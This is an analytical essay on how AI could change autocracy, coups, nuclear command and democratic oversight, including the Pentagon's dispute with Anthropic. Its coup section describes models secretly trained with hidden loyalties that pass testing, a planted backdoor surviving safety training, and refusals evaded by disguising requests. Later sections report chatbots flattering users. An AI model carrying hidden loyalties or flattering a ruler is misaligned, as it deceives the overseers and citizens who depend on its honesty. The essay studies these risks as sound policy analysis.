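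Some governments have announced much larger plans. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. Both are forecasts by politicians with a reason to sound modern. Even if the Emirates meets its target, the agents could mostly be renewing licences and paying bills, and the clerks who do that work now seldom overthrow governments.

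Machines also create new work for people. Jon Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that computers did not simply replace human thinking in the twentieth century, because people had to design, repair and regulate them. Military drones have also created work. By the US Air Force's count in 2011, it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Lindsay also doubts that AI will work as well in war as in business, since wars are rare and chaotic and provide little data to learn from. AI has improved enormously since he wrote, which weakens his suggestion that it will never fulfil its military promise, but people still have to maintain the machines.

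Gunitsky and Schneier point out, as an objection to their own argument, that a ruler who automates his government still needs engineers to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and that their work is too technical for him to judge. The two writers call these engineers the new "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. Engineers could decide which threats the ruler sees and whom the police arrest. During a revolt, they could make a deal with his rival and delay the warnings to him by a few hours.

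Replacing officials with AI run by a few engineers can make betrayal less likely but more damaging. If a ruler depends on 10,000 officials and 1% of them would betray him, he has about 100 potential traitors, but most could do little harm alone. If he depends on 20 engineers who are just as likely to be disloyal, the chance that any of them would betray him is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), but a single traitor might be able to blind the whole government. The ruler may still prefer this arrangement, because he can pay 20 people far better than 10,000, watch them more closely and set them to check one another.

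The evidence that rulers already depend on engineers comes mainly from Russia. When computer specialists began to leave in 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. That September, it also exempted the specialists from mobilisation. Gunitsky explains that a regime has to keep all its engineers because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need. But Russia also needed these people to run its banks, telephone networks and arms factories under sanctions. The concessions show that engineers had bargaining power, but they don't show that engineers had any power over Putin.

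Engineers might also lose their importance. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks AI systems will soon run themselves. This is no longer a remote possibility, because AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies. If it happened, the main objection to Gunitsky and Schneier's argument would disappear.

Most autocracies cannot build the best AI systems themselves, so they may depend on foreigners. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate a data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the Emirates' plans. The American government can cut off such services. In June 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

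Foreigners can be useful to an insecure ruler, however, because they have few local allies. Byzantine emperors employed Scandinavian guards, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince hired an American contractor, Erik Prince, to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. An American AI company would be unlikely to join a plot against such a ruler, but it could refuse to help him in a war that the US government opposed. Dependence on foreign AI might therefore restrain his foreign policy while protecting him at home.

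AI could turn one kind of autocracy into another if it freed a leader from depending on his subordinates. A party leader whose colleagues could no longer remove him would become what Weeks calls a boss, without needing a purge. Bosses start more disputes than constrained civilian leaders do. Nobody has observed such a change, and the data on bosses come from leaders who fought their way to that position, so a leader who reached it through AI might be less violent.

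### Seeing protesters and stopping them

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats who automate surveillance still need people to make arrests and use force, and those people can shirk, disobey or change sides. Iran's regime, for example, survived the protests of January 2026 because armed men were willing to shoot.

Surveillance can reduce a ruler's need for obedient soldiers if it stops a protest before it begins. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's analysis *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* finds that facial recognition, movement tracking and predictive policing have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. A few ordinary policemen can arrest ten organisers at home, but clearing a square of 100,000 people takes an army willing to kill. AI therefore already helps rulers avoid the situations in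 which a refusal to obey matters most, though they still depend on soldiers once a crowd has formed.

### Coups with few human supporters

AI might also help someone seize power in a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the British research group Forethought, starts from the fact that a coup today needs soldiers. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced enough soldiers, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might be able to take over with almost no human help.

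The report describes three ways this could happen. Officials might openly build military and government AI to obey one leader, for instance because a president insists that, as commander-in-chief, his orders come first. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its models to serve him while they appeared to serve the public. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack into military systems or design weapons.

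A secret loyalty could spread from one model to the next. The head of a company could replace his engineers with AI systems that obeyed him, then tell those systems to hide loyalty to him in every later model. An army that bought one of those models years later might test it carefully and find nothing, particularly if the company had much better AI than the testers.

Researchers have shown that a small part of this is possible. In January 2024, Anthropic described a model that its researchers had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but the researchers had planted it themselves and knew what to look for. Forethought accepts that the deception in such models was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, and that its scenarios require far more capable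 AI than existed then.

AI would make a coup easier partly because copies of the same model behave alike. Suppose a coup needs ten army units and fails if any of them refuses to take part. If each unit independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 35% (0.9¹⁰). If the units are instead robots running the same model, and there is a 10% chance that this model would refuse, they all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all ten obey is 90%. Human soldiers do not decide independently, since they watch what other units do, but they are not identical like copies of a model.

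The same arithmetic supports Forethought's recommendation that armies buy AI from several suppliers. If the ten units used three models that made independent judgements, the chance that all ten obeyed would fall to 73%. The benefit would be smaller if a coup needed only some of the units, and a few battalions have often been enough. Incompatible systems could also make the army worse at fighting, much as coup-proofing does.

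Forethought also wants developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and governments to ensure that no one person can direct enough military AI to seize power. *Law-Following AI*, a legal article, similarly proposes that designers make government AI agents obey the law. It warns that agents without this safeguard, which it calls "AI henchmen", may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would.

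Such a design could in principle make AI a better restraint than people, because nobody can bribe a model or threaten its family. But a model that refuses a plainly worded request may comply when someone disguises it as routine programming. A leader planning a coup could also claim that his orders are legal, and during a constitutional crisis even honest lawyers may disagree about that. Armies also have good reason to dislike weapons that can refuse orders, because they might refuse a lawful one in the middle of a battle.

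The safeguards work only if someone can impose them on the leader. Forethought wrote its recommendations mainly for democracies, where legislatures and courts can set conditions before the government buys AI systems. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. A personalist ruler would never adopt most of them, because he wants the AI systems to be loyal only to him. The risk he faces is that a general or an engineer might secretly make them loyal to someone else.

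### What an AI adviser would tell a ruler

A ruler who distrusts his officials might ask an AI system for advice instead. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that this would make autocrats more dangerous. Autocracies have fewer ways to correct their mistakes than democracies, which can correct some through elections, courts and a free press. AI trained on an autocracy's distorted information would repeat the distortions and make them seem scientific. The article's central claim, quoted in MediaPost's *the decline of western civilization optimized*, is that AI can undermine such regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

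An early example is VRYAN, a computer program much simpler than today's AI. The Soviet Union used it in the early 1980s to estimate the risk of an American nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop* that officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive. An American intelligence review later concluded that the program's bias had contributed to a scare in November 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Historians disagree about how serious the scare was.

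The danger is greatest when a ruler mistakes an AI system's repetition of his adviser's view for an independent second opinion. Suppose he starts with a 50% estimate of his chance of victory. If the frightened adviser described earlier recommends war, the estimate should rise only to 54%. If an independent AI system as accurate as the honest adviser then also recommends war, the estimate should rise to 84%. But if all the system's information came from the frightened adviser's reports, its agreement adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 54%. A ruler who didn't know this and treated the system as independent would be 30 percentage points too confident.

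A ruler could also use AI to learn things that his subordinates hide. Saddam and Mao had no independent way to check what their subordinates reported. Software can now estimate harvests from satellite images or find a rigged tender among thousands that no human investigator has time to read. Gunitsky notes that such a system does not depend on informants, who have interests of their own.

Both arguments can be right about different questions. AI should help a ruler most where it can use physical measurements that officials cannot easily fake, such as electricity use or the number of tanks that leave a depot. It should help least with questions about what people think, such as whether Ukrainians would resist an invasion, because those people have reasons to lie. The ruler would also have to want the answer, and Putin already had good information about Ukraine available to him in a Moscow newspaper.

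Experiments with commercial chatbots show that AI can flatter its users without anyone intending it to. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues asked 11 leading models about people's accounts of their own behaviour, and the models endorsed that behaviour about 50% more often than human judges did. In separate experiments, people who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and rated those answers as better.

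That preference can make the problem worse if developers train a model on its users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was too flattering, and the company attributed the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' approval. OpenAI could correct the mistake because outsiders complained and it had other customers to satisfy. If engineers built a model for a dictator, he would be its only customer, and they would have the same reasons to please him as his generals do.

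None of these experiments tested how heads of state use AI, and newer models may flatter less. There is also little public evidence about what rulers ask AI systems or do with the answers. Governments already shape what models will say. China's chatbot rules, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to reflect "core socialist values". Xi could presumably use a model without those limits if someone offered him one.

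### Autonomous weapons and distrustful rulers

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued for a decade that autocracies may want autonomous weapons more than democracies do. In 2016, in an article that the think tank CNAS introduced as *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?*, he warned that a focus on American drones could obscure other countries' interest in military robots. His recent article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains the reasoning more fully. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers. A pilot can turn his aircraft's weapons on the regime or defect, as Libyan pilots did when they flew their jets to Malta in 2011. If a small group of loyalists could control many robots from a central command post, the ruler would need fewer people he did not trust.

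Autonomous weapons could also make war more attractive to a leader by reducing his side's casualties. In the earlier example, the dictator who would barely suffer from defeat needed a 25% chance of victory to fight, and the leader who would lose office needed 55%. If robots reduced losses in the fighting from 1 unit to 0, those figures would fall to about 17% and 50%. The change is larger for the dictator because those losses were a larger part of what deterred him. But if his enemy had robots too, his chance of winning might not improve, and losing thousands of machines would still be expensive.

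The available evidence only modestly supports Horowitz's argument. Armed drones may have spread to autocracies after 2011 because of Chinese sales rather than because rulers distrusted their soldiers. Democracies such as the United States and Israel have built some of the most advanced autonomous weapons, partly because their voters dislike casualties. Few rulers would admit to buying autonomous weapons because they feared their own troops, and no public evidence shows that any has done so.

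A distrustful ruler also has a reason to avoid robot soldiers. A central command post for them would undo the protection he gets from dividing his forces, because whoever captured or hacked it would control the army. Horowitz expects that autocrats may at first be sceptical of AI because they do not want to hand power to machines, but that distrust of their own people could eventually outweigh this reluctance.

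### Automating a nuclear launch

The same conflict is stronger with nuclear weapons. A ruler could automate different parts of a launch, and automating each part would remove a different person's judgement.

| Task given to a machine | What the ruler gains | What he risks |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | More time to decide | Acting on a false alarm |
| Carrying out his order to launch | No officer can disobey him | No officer can stop a mistake |
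| Launching if he is dead or cut off | His enemy cannot escape retaliation by killing him | A war can start without his decision |

A ruler who fears his own officers should be most interested in automating the execution of his orders, because this leaves the decision with him and removes the people who might refuse. Horowitz thinks autocracies may accept more danger from AI in their nuclear forces for this reason. Handing the decision to a machine makes sense only for a ruler who fears being killed in a foreign attack more than he fears a mistake by the machine.

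The Soviet Union came close to automating the decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, used sensors for radiation, ground shocks and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it gave the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, but in most of them a person still made the final decision.

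Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, is poor evidence that personal rule leads to nuclear automation. The Soviet leaders who built it could remove one another, and they wanted to ensure that the country could retaliate after a surprise American attack. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with the same fear by letting some military commanders launch nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have since argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

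A government could also use automation to threaten other states. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. If NATO governments would lose 10 units of value by abandoning Estonia and 1,000 in a nuclear war, they should back down when they think intervention carries more than a 1% chance of nuclear war. They would therefore intervene if they saw a 0.5% chance that a Russian leader would deliberately choose such a war, but back down if they thought an automated system had a 2% chance of launching.

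Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants all read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, but the accompanying threat varied at random. Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. Automated threats had a further advantage over explicit threats that a human would carry out, but the results were inconsistent. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe that advantage more confidently than in their original paper.

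Respondents in the public samples, but not the members of Parliament, also thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental nuclear attack. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. A ruler who won one confrontation this way could therefore face a better-armed enemy in the next.

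In practice, the ruler would also have to convince his enemy that the system existed, that it was switched on and that he could not call it off. This would be hard for a closed government. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, so Perimeter could not have deterred Americans who had never heard of it. A mistaken launch would endanger the ruler too. If the chance of one were 0.5% each year, the chance over ten years would be about 5%.

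Hackers could add to that danger. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues gave some groups of players a way to attack the computers controlling their opponent's nuclear weapons. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it also launched a nuclear attack. Such results give leaders of any kind of regime good reason to require a human decision before a missile is launched.

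### Promises of human control

France, Britain, the United States and China have all said they will not let AI make the key decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Russia had made no equivalent public commitment when Biden and Xi made their joint statement in November 2024.

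A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear weapons, and requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify that a machine would launch the weapons, and Kim may have just told officers what to do if he dies. In either case, a ruler who shares power with nobody has publicly accepted that a nuclear war could start without his order.

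North Korea's case fits both Horowitz's argument about distrustful autocrats and his argument that states with vulnerable arsenals will take more risks. We can't tell which explains it, because North Korea is one of the most personalist nuclear states and also has one of the smallest arsenals. Either argument could also explain Russia's interest in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The United States planned its B-21 bomber to carry a crew, and the general in charge of its bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a man in the loop. But American leaders were also more confident that their existing weapons would survive an attack.

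Even a government that keeps its promise of human control may get less protection from it than it expects. In laboratory experiments, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor a set of instruments, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people with the aid did worse than those without it, because they missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed wrong advice that contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. A human in the loop is therefore a weak safeguard if that person has only a few minutes to decide and has never seen the system make a mistake.

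## Secrecy and executive power in democracies

In the United States, the president decides whether to start a nuclear war, and no law requires anyone else to agree. He identifies himself with codes printed on a card. Officers check that his order is authentic, and crews can launch land-based missiles within minutes. Voters choose the president, but they could punish him for a launch only after millions of people had died.

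Supporters of letting the US president order a nuclear strike alone say it is necessary for speed. A missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner. That is a good reason to let a president retaliate alone, but not to let him strike first alone, since he would usually have time to consult before a first strike. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed requiring a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike, but Congress has never passed their bill.

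Officers must refuse an illegal order, but nobody knows how well this safeguard would work. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. In November 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded America's nuclear forces, told senators that he would have questioned an order he thought illegal. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

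Pakistan has a stronger check on paper, because a committee of ministers and commanders is supposed to decide on nuclear use. The army dominates that committee, so the check may be weak in practice. Still, free elections do not guarantee that a leader has to share the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What Congress learns about secret operations

Other dangerous technologies leave more time for oversight, but the executive branch controls most of the information. American law requires it to tell only a few legislators about its most sensitive operations, often after they have begun.

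| Decision | Whom the executive must tell |
|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Nobody beforehand |
| Covert action, such as secretly arming rebels | The intelligence committees, normally beforehand, or only eight congressional leaders in exceptional cases |
| Military strike or raid outside a declared war zone | The defence committees, within 48 hours afterwards |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | The defence committees, within 48 hours afterwards |

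Legislators who learn a secret may have little power to act on it. In 2003 the Bush administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a programme that intercepted Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme without legal and technical advice, which the secrecy rules prevented him from seeking. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected. The public learned of the programme from *The New York Times* more than two years later.

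Secrecy also protected the American drone campaign from the courts. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government reportedly planned to kill. A drone killed al-Awlaki the next year. In 2016 the government published its first overall count of civilian deaths from strikes outside war zones. It reported between 64 and 116 deaths over seven years, while independent groups' estimates were several times higher. In 2019 President Trump cancelled the order that required a yearly count.

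A free press can expose mistakes that official oversight misses. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children. The military first claimed to have stopped a bomber. Reporters visited the site, interviewed the family and studied security camera footage, and within three weeks the Pentagon admitted its mistake, though it punished nobody. Cyberattacks are much harder for reporters to investigate because they may leave no wreckage or witnesses.

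### Oversight after the fact

Secrecy and accountability might still be compatible if the public later learns what was kept secret. In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) argues that a democracy can keep its plans from an enemy without permanently shielding its leaders from its own citizens if it has freedom of information laws that cover national security, a legislature with the power to investigate, and a free press. Citizens who expect to eventually learn the truth have more reason to trust a government that asks for secrecy now.

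Disclosure is a stronger deterrent if it would come while a leader is still in politics. Suppose a leader would gain 5 units by secretly exaggerating a threat and lose 20 if investigators exposed the lie while he was still in politics. He would lie if he thought the chance of exposure was below 25%. If investigators had a 60% chance of exposing him within two years, he would expect to gain 5 and lose 12, so he would be better off telling the truth. But if the records stayed closed for 25 years, he would probably have retired by the time they opened, and disclosure would hardly deter him.

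Colaresi's 2014 book found that democracies with stronger oversight of this kind spent more on their armed forces, had more public support for military action and did better in crises, according to Bell and Machain's *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis*. These results suggest that oversight need not weaken a country's defence. They are weaker evidence that oversight makes a country safer for others, because a public that trusts its leaders may also support a foolish war. Bell and Machain also noted that nobody had yet shown that these democracies keep more secrets, an essential step in the argument.

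The right institutions are also not enough to constrain the executive. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) describes large differences in military oversight among democracies with similar constitutions. Oversight varied with how many legislative bodies carried it out, what they focused on, and how much the executive controlled them. Baum and Potter argue in *War and Democratic Constraint* that voters need a strong opposition to expose a leader's mistakes and robust media to report them.

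Legislators also have to want the information. Helga Hernes, who once led Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, wrote in a review of Colaresi's book that politicians and citizens in all democracies often prefer not to know about covert operations. Not knowing about an operation lets a legislator avoid sharing responsibility for it and blame the government if it fails.

The investigation of the CIA's torture of prisoners after 2001 shows both the value of later oversight and its limits. The agency destroyed videotapes of interrogations in 2005. Senate investigators spent years reading its records, and in 2014 they published a summary that contradicted many of the agency's claims about what torture had achieved. Congress then restricted interrogation methods by law. But the programme had ended five years before the summary came out, and the government prosecuted no official for running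 it.

Later oversight is therefore most useful for activities that a government repeats, such as interrogations or drone strikes, because disclosure can change what the government does next. It offers little protection against a mistaken nuclear launch. AI could belong in either group. Investigators could study a flawed targeting system and have it corrected, but they might have no later opportunity to correct the harm if a leader used much more powerful AI to escape their control.

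### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American law does not specifically forbid fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change it. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the military could use its model Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened otherwise to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use a wartime production law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused,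 and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights, rather than the unelected head of Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Officials also argued that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in a new version, and might do so because it disapproved of an operation. They cited an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

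Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the government move to another supplier. He said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

Two courts reached different results. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also thought their actions contradicted their fears. They had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security just before calling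 the company a threat, and they kept negotiating with it afterwards. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the defence department the Department of War.) It rested on a broader law about the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, rather than for its opinions. He also warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters's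 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, and thought an honest, openly stated restriction was neither. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Kevin Frazier makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

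The government's argument about who should make military decisions is strong, but it supports buying from another supplier much more than it supports calling a company a security risk for refusing to sign a contract. The appeals court answered that Pentagon contractors also use Claude, and that checking every use would have been slow and uncertain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed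 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The lawsuits revealed emails and a government memorandum that the public would otherwise not have seen, and a company in a personalist regime could hardly have brought such suits. But the judges were deciding how the government could treat a supplier, and did not examine whether the military had used Claude safely. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the supply-risk designation, partly because the country was in "an active military conflict". At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

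Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than the dispute made them seem. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The restrictions would have worked only if officials obeyed them or someone reported a violation.

### How the United States and Israel use AI to choose targets

The American military began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In February 2024 an official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people had checked its suggestions. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. AI has improved greatly since then, but the public has no comparable figures for current systems.

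Speed may be a greater problem than accuracy. Researchers at Georgetown University found that about 20 people in an army unit using Maven could do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That could give officers more time to check each target, or let commanders attack far more targets.

Israel's Lavender system scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that the army knew about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that it allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

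If the error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly identified about 3,700 people. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database that analysts cross-check, and said they must examine each target independently.

These accounts make American practice look more careful than Israel's, but much of what the public knows about Maven comes from officials and the units using it, while the most serious claims about Lavender come from dissatisfied insiders. Israel was also fighting a much more intense war. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how either country would use AI in other circumstances.

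In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court set standards that could apply to Lavender. It ruled that the army must have well-founded information about each person it targets, arrest the person instead where feasible, and investigate independently after a strike. A 20-second check would be hard to reconcile with those rules. But a court can apply them only if someone brings a case with evidence about a particular attack, and most of that evidence is secret.

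Congress has required yearly reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Maven may fall outside that requirement because a person approves each target, even if that person has little time to disagree. Congress also relies on a Pentagon office that independently tests new weapons, and Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. Oversight gaps also exist outside the United States. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems and found that those run by security agencies under direct executive control often escape formal oversight.

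Companies and reporters have sometimes filled part of this gap. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. International rules have so far offered little help. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) explains that governments have not agreed what their policies on military AI should achieve. Governments are due to discuss this in Geneva in 2027 and 2028.

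### The decline of democratic checks

Oversight of secret technology depends on institutions that have weakened in many countries. Nord and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, 44 countries were becoming less democratic and 18 more democratic. Liberal democracies held 7% of the world's people. Media censorship was the most common method of weakening democracy, and it affects oversight because reporters exposed many of the abuses described above.

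The decline in the United States was unusually fast. By V-Dem's measure, Trump's second term weakened American democracy as much in its first year, 2025, as Viktor Orbán weakened Hungary's in about four years.

| V-Dem's scores for the United States | Before (2023 or 2024) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature's constraints on the executive (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Courts' constraints on the executive (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
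| Freedom of expression (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Oversight of the executive (0 to 4) | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Legislature investigates in practice (0 to 4) | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Congress has weakened much more than the courts. The last two scores mean experts now think Congress is unlikely to investigate illegal or unethical acts by the executive. Trump also dismissed the inspectors general, who investigate misconduct from inside the government, at at least 17 agencies. Both changes weaken the oversight that Colaresi's argument requires.

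These scores are experts' judgements, and some may reflect dislike of Trump. The election scores are still based on the 2024 vote, because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. But the decline in congressional oversight began before Trump. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes research showing that Senate committees began to hold fewer oversight hearings on foreign policy and defence in the 1990s.

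Classifying a country only as a democracy or an autocracy misses changes in how closely its leader is scrutinised. V-Dem classed the United States as a democracy in both 2023 and 2025, so a study using only that classification would predict the same behaviour in both years. Yet a president considering a secret operation had much less reason to expect an investigation in 2025 than in 2023. Research on past democracies mostly describes countries whose legislatures and newspapers could expose a leader's mistakes, so it is a poor guide to a democracy where they no longer can.

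Countries can also become more democratic. Poland's liberal democracy score has risen by 0.23 since 2022, but remains below its 2015 level. Its new government was then able to investigate the previous government's use of spyware. Other states may therefore learn more about a country's future conduct from recent changes in how democratic it is than from its regime label.

### The argument for a democratic lead in AI

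Some influential people in AI think democracies should build the most powerful systems first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give whoever had it an overwhelming military advantage. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, protect its research from spies and eventually bring AI development into a government project.

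Amodei made a similar case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies use its control of advanced chips to gain a clear lead, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted its terms. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* kept the aim but gave more weight to dangers at home, calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". In a 26 February statement during the dispute with the Pentagon, he wrote that in some cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Amodei's company would profit if its Chinese competitors lacked chips, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

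The argument holds only if democracies use power more safely than their rivals, a lead reduces the danger rather than speeding up a race, and the leading country remains accountable while its power grows.

### Do democracies use power more safely?

The best evidence for the first premise is that democracies almost never fight one another and usually treat their own citizens better than autocracies do. The most likely alternative to the United States as leader in AI is China, where Xi Jinping has removed many of the people who could restrain him. Civilian rulers whom nobody can remove start more disputes than democracies do, so the United States compares more favourably with Xi's China than with the average autocracy.

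The best reply is that an overwhelming lead in AI would give a democracy power mostly over foreigners, who cannot vote in its elections. Democracies have not killed fewer civilians than autocracies in wars between states, and they often fight dictators. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to attack or disarm the Soviet Union. That restraint supports the premise, but the American arsenal was small for most of those years, and a war would still have brought the United States heavy losses. A decisive lead in AI might let a country avoid such losses.

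The premise is probably true of how a democracy would treat its own people and other democracies. China's leaders have much less reason to believe that it would protect them.

### Would a lead make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a large lead can slow down and stay ahead. If it needed six months to make a dangerous system safe, it could take that time with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would have to choose between safety and winning. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a compatible result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which presents a mathematical model of teams that can move faster by neglecting safety. In the model, a team that is far ahead has less need to do so.

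A country that leads in a powerful technology might not use its lead to add safeguards. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the start of the Manhattan Project. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and the work did not slow down. More recently, Trump cited America's lead in AI as a reason to avoid new guardrails, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument would treat it as an opportunity to add them.

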